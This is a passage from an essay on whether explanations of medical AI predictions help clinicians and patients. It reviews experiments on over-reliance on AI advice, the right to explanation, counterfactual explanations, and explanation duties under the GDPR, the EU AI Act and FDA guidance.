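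That is a gain of 5.1 points at p = 0.75, but it becomes a loss below about p = 0.47. The Danish schizophrenia model's flags were right 10.8% of the time. If psychiatrists responded to its flags as these participants responded to advice, the fuller display would lower the score by about 6.5 points. Psychiatrists might well respond differently, especially if they knew how rarely the flags were right, but a display that increases agreement whether or not the model is right is a poor choice for a model with many false alarms.

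*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a stronger effect when a language model's answers came with a supporting citation. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. Physicians who were right switched to the model's wrong answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one. The gap between good and bad switches was therefore 26 percentage points without a citation and 12 with one. The comparison sorts answers by whether they had a citation, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. A citation also doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, though physicians may treat it as a reason to believe the answer.

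### Heatmaps that pointed to the problem

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA that included deliberately biased models. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians first saw two cases without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray marking the areas the model had supposedly used.

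One biased model, for example, predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan reports that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these older patients. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data):

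| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the damage from the biased models. Even in the best case, clinicians would have been better off without those models.

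The heatmaps highlighted the problem, so the failure must have come later. Either the clinicians didn't understand what the highlighted areas meant, or they understood but didn't discount the prediction enough. Jabbour favored the first possibility, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Explanations in words didn't clearly protect clinicians either. In the antidepressant study, Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three of them wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as the best choice (1), fair (0.5) or the worst (0). The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice. When the advice was wrong, it depended on the explanation as follows:

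| Explanation of the wrong advice | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.250 to 0.345 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.311 | 0.262 to 0.359 |
| Four items from the patient's history | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 | 0.277 to 0.376 |

Clinicians scored lowest with the list of four items, which resembles the output of LIME or SHAP. They did significantly worse with it than without advice, but not significantly worse than with unexplained wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. The rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, may have helped a little, but the intervals overlap too much to tell.

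The clinicians also gained little from correct advice. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with advice, almost exactly what they had scored without it. The study used only five basic patient descriptions. The researchers also told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn how much to rely on any one model.

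### A readable model that hid its mistakes

Rudin's answer to misleading explanations was to use a model that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

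In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a short formula were the best at guessing what price the model would predict. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. But people who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the apartment itself.

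Two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the other participants did. In the other, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They made better estimates, and showing them the formula made no significant difference. Among participants who didn't see the message, showing the formula again made them worse at correcting the model's price.

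Doctors who know a disease well might do better than the members of the public who priced apartments. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia models were also studying the models, with no patient waiting for a decision. A model can be readable enough for that kind of study and still distract a doctor during an appointment.

### When explanations helped

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 participants. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Two other studies found that explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as supporters of explanations usually argue they should. But in three studies,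 wrong advice did more damage when it came with an explanation.

The results are mixed partly because the studies differed in how often the advice was right. In 2024, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

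*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In the study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 real cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answers in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

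Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors, and it may have, compared with the list of five. When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80.0% of the time with the list and 30.4% with the step-by-step reasoning. But the figure was also about 30% for radiologists who saw little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). The last two figures come from different cases, but they don't suggest that radiologists checked the reasoning closely.

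GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases in which the format mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favored the reasoning. The benefit may well be real, but it probably came more from GPT-4 giving better advice and clinicians more readily accepting its correct diagnoses than from clinicians catching its errors.

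*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians. Biased answers removed much of that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

### The false-reassurance argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to do what people want them to do in decisions about individual patients. A heatmap, for instance, shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not what in that part influenced it. If the bright area covers a diseased part of the lung, a doctor may assume that the model recognized the disease, when something else in the same place could have influenced the output.

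Boris Babic and colleagues made a related point in Science that year. They wrote that explanations of this kind give people "the false impression that we understand it better", and called the result "ersatz understanding" (both quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

Some evidence suggests that explanations can falsely reassure clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

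*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such criticisms and defends explanation methods. One good reply to the critics is that developers can use these methods to find faults before a model reaches patients. LIME's word lists, for example, revealed that a classifier of religious messages relied on words from their headers. Although the model's formula distracted participants in their study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used it to find where the model would fail. They noticed how much it added for a bathroom and designed their odd apartments accordingly.

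Developers have the time and data to test what an explanation suggests, but a doctor with one patient usually doesn't. So explanations can be useful to developers even if Ghassemi and colleagues are right about individual patients. But developers who see a batch of sensible-looking explanations can also be falsely reassured and stop looking for faults.

### Alternatives to an explanation

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people judge the AI's reliability and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Hospitals can try several remedies of both kinds without explaining how a model reached its prediction.

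A system can display an estimated probability that its answer is right. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, the display improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty, perhaps because they stopped checking. If the estimate is poorly calibrated, the display can make a wrong answer look especially safe. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomized trial that began in January 2026 and combines ChatGPT-5.1's overall accuracy with a color-coded signal of its confidence in each case.

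A system can abstain from answering when a case looks unlike its training data. Suppose a model is right in 90% of 80 familiar cases and 50% of 20 unfamiliar ones, while doctors are right in 70% of the unfamiliar ones. Following the model every time gives 82 correct answers, while leaving the unfamiliar cases to the doctors gives 86. But the system has to detect which cases are unfamiliar. Abstaining also wouldn't have prevented the asthma error in the pneumonia models, because their training data included patients with asthma.

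A label could state which patients researchers tested a model on and how often its flags were right. A general practitioner who read such a label for the Danish model would see that the test didn't cover patients like theirs. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which sharing a model's performance figures increased clinicians' trust. A good label should lower their trust in a model with weak results.

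The apartment experiments suggest that asking for people's own judgment before showing them the model's helps them notice unusual cases, but it may also make them cling to a wrong first answer, as the dermatologists did. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The better order may depend on whether the doctor or the model is more often wrong about the kind of patient being assessed.

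If psychiatrists recorded their own estimate before seeing a schizophrenia flag, the clinic could count how often flags changed their decisions. Finding out how many of those changes were for the better would take up to five years.

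## Reasons owed to the person the prediction is about

During those five years, the patient has to live with the flag. Suppose a model like the Danish one flags a 19-year-old student as likely to develop schizophrenia. About nine in ten of the Danish model's flags were wrong. Her flag may lead only to an extra interview, but it may also stay in her file, and later doctors who read it could mistake ordinary stress for a symptom. Friends or employers might treat her differently if they found out. If a doctor prescribes her antipsychotic drugs as a precaution, she risks weight gain, stiffness and tremor, even though she will probably never develop schizophrenia.

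A good track record can give a psychiatrist good reason to take the flag seriously, but it doesn't settle what the psychiatrist owes the student. The student may want an explanation so she can contest an error, such as a stranger's hospital admission in her file. She may want to know what she could change to lower her risk. Or she may expect people who make decisions about her to give her their reasons, as a matter of respect.

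If the flag is correct, her file has no errors and nothing she does would lower her risk, then an explanation of the prediction couldn't help her contest or change anything. But a psychiatrist who called her in for regular checks and refused to say why would be treating her badly. The psychiatrist owes her a reason for the decision, which is different from a reason for the prediction. He or she could tell her that about one in nine of these flags turns out to be right, that an interview takes an hour, and that catching the illness early helps. She could weigh those reasons, and dispute the last one, even if nobody knew how the model had calculated her score.

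The same answer would be far from enough if the psychiatrist wanted to medicate her against her will, because it includes nothing about her except the score. So acting on a reliable but unexplained prediction can wrong someone, depending on the action.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that institutions often owe people more than courtesy. In outline:

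1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. It is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, act on the rules and get mistakes corrected.
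3. This interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it.
4. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, whether computers or officials make them.
5. People need explanations to protect it, because evidence that something went wrong is often not enough.
6. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
7. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

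A public psychiatric service fits the third premise fairly well, since a patient who needs care may have nowhere else to go.

For the fifth premise, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with so little evidence would not have known that they had grounds to complain, because they would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

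The premise is less convincing for the student, because a fresh assessment may protect her better than an explanation would. A psychiatrist who hasn't seen her score could find her well without knowing why the model flagged her. But the assessment wouldn't reveal the stranger's admission in her file, which could mislead the next doctor too. *No right to an explanation* goes further, arguing that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision.

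Vredenburgh makes the demand for explanation easier to meet by asking for less than a full account of each decision. People would get the general rule, the reasons for having it, and information about what tends to cause the outcome they want. They would also have free access to experts who can interpret this, as caseworkers do for people on welfare. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

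Australia's system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how much it can help people to know the general rule behind a decision. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. The system would assign them $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing, and could demand the benefits back. Once campaigners publicized the rule, people could see the mistake and challenge their debts without knowing anything more about their own cases.

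But that rule can be stated in one sentence, and nobody has found a comparable sentence for Deep Patient. Vredenburgh suggests explaining a complex model through a simpler one that imitates it, and calls such techniques cheap. Even if they are, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the simpler model too.

Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure that keeps them from learning how to meet the rules. A more abstract explanation may be enough when a decision distributes benefits. On this view, a clinic could presumably use an unexplained score to offer the student an interview, but not to medicate her by force.

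### Accuracy and human reasons

Patients might prefer a more accurate model to a more explainable one. Suppose an opaque model catches 20 of every 100 future cases and a readable one catches 17, with the same number of false alarms. Requiring the readable model would leave three more people without an early warning, and each could object that their own treatment matters more than an explanation for somebody else. If the warning leads to effective care, that seems a strong objection to a general ban on opaque models. The objection is weaker if nobody has shown that earlier warnings improve patients' health, as with schizophrenia. The readable model may also be almost as accurate as the opaque one, as the additive models of pneumonia were.

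Vredenburgh applies the same requirement to officials and algorithms, so models aren't held to a higher standard. Human decision-makers also give unreliable reasons, as the stockings experiment showed, but the requirement is mostly that the stated reasons justify the decision, not that they reveal the motives behind it. If a psychiatrist writes "she hears voices when she is alone", the student can reply that she meant her neighbors, and the decision loses its support even if something else first worried the psychiatrist.

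This is a good reply. A psychiatrist who examines the student can find reasons that don't depend on the model. If the clinic acts only because the score is high, it can defend its general policy on scores but can't say what about the student justifies the decision.

### The smallest change that would alter the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for the result to be different. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The method looks for an altered record x′ that minimizes

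λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's real record, f is the model, y is the result they wanted, and d is the distance between the real record and the altered one. A larger λ forces the model's output for the altered record closer to y. One way to measure distance is to divide the size of the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, and add up the results.

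Suppose a lender gives 10 points for every €1,000 of income, takes away 20 for every €1,000 of debt, adds 20 for every year in the current job, and requires 200 points. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €9,000 and two years in her job gets 300 − 180 + 40 = 160. Any of these changes would earn her the missing 40 points:

| Input | Change needed | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
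| Income | €4,000 more | €10,000 | 0.4 |
| Debt | €2,000 less | €4,000 | 0.5 |
| Years in job | 2 more | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The smallest change that would have reversed the decision is in her income, so the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €34,000. The lender can work this out for a neural network too, by running it on altered records, though it may be hard to prove that no smaller change exists.

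The statement is true, but it may not help her. Suppose she has already repaid €3,000 of the debt, but the lender's file doesn't show it. Her correct score is 220, and she should have got the loan. An explanation that mentions only income gives her no reason to check the debt, so several counterfactuals would help her more than the smallest one alone.

She might also follow the advice and fail again. If she moves to a new job that pays €34,000, her years in the job drop to zero, and her score is 340 − 180 + 0 = 160, the same as before. The explanation assumed that her income could rise while everything else stayed the same.

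For the student, suppose the clinic flags scores above 0.6 and hers is 0.64. Her score might fall below the line if:

- she were 35 instead of 19
- she had not been admitted to a psychiatric ward last year
- she had gone to three fewer appointments
- a doctor's note did not contain the words "the voices"

She can't change her age or last year's admission. She could cancel future appointments, but that would lower her score without lowering her risk, and she might miss care she needs. Researchers have linked heavy cannabis use to psychosis. If she uses cannabis heavily and stops, she may lower her risk, but her score won't change if the hospital doesn't record cannabis use. To decide what to do, she needs to know what causes the illness, and that has to come from medical research, not from the model. Vredenburgh draws the same distinction when she asks for information about what causes outcomes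 in the world rather than what changes a model's output.

The list is much more useful for contesting an error. If the admission was someone else's, or the voices were her neighbors', she knows what to dispute and why it matters.

### A phone contract and the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face further limits. Article 15(1)(h) also lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22.

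The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

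An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to explain in plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and could not use complexity as an excuse. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

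A printout of Deep Patient's 21 million weights would therefore be insufficient. Counterfactuals are a realistic way for an organization with an opaque model to comply, since it only has to run the model again with different inputs. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is harder to meet. A SHAP chart may be easy to read, but models that combine the inputs in different ways can produce the same chart. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to judge what explanation of CK's credit score was sufficient, so it remains open whether a few counterfactuals would be enough for a large network.

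The student may not be covered at all, because the decision is not solely automated if a psychiatrist examines her and really makes it. But having a human sign the form is not enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. A clinic that almost always followed the flags might be in a similar position. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

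### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation, which applies even if a person makes the final decision. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

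A bank using an opaque model could comply with this more easily than with the GDPR. It could tell an applicant what the score was, how much it counted and what else the bank considered, without describing how the model produced the score. That explanation would be harder to defend if the score decided the matter, because the main element of the decision would then be a number nobody could explain.

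Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and emergency triage. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk through the EU's medical device rules, which are listed in Annex I. Article 86 would thus cover a case like CK's credit score but probably not the student's schizophrenia score, although a mistake in her score could do far more harm.

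Article 86 formally applies now, but it is unclear whether anyone can use the right it grants before 2 December 2027. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no later date of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amending law known as the AI Omnibus left the general date in place. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the classification rules. It has no special provision for Article 86. For Annex III systems, the classification rules apply from 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

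### Software whose basis a clinician can review

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software lets health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

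The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software has become easier for opaque models to meet. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the 2022 version called for a detailed description of the inputs and the algorithm's logic, which would be hard to provide for a machine-learning model. Developers can now describe their general approach instead. According to the National Law Review, they should also give clinicians the relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. The FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates.

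The maker of a schizophrenia model could list its inputs, describe how it trained and tested the model, and show the psychiatrist the student's admissions and the note about voices. Because the forecast covers five years, the psychiatrist would have time to read them. That might satisfy this condition, though the software would also have to meet the others. The psychiatrist could then form an independent opinion of the student but still wouldn't know why the model scored the student 0.64. The psychiatrist would be reviewing the evidence about the patient more than the basis for the score.

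An opaque model that fails the condition can still be legal, but it would count as a device, and its maker would have to satisfy the FDA's device rules. Under those rules, evidence of how well the model works can matter more than whether anyone can explain it. The condition is meant to protect the psychiatrist's judgment and gives the student no right to an explanation. If the maker sent the score straight to the student's phone, the exclusion would not apply, because it covers only software that supports health professionals.
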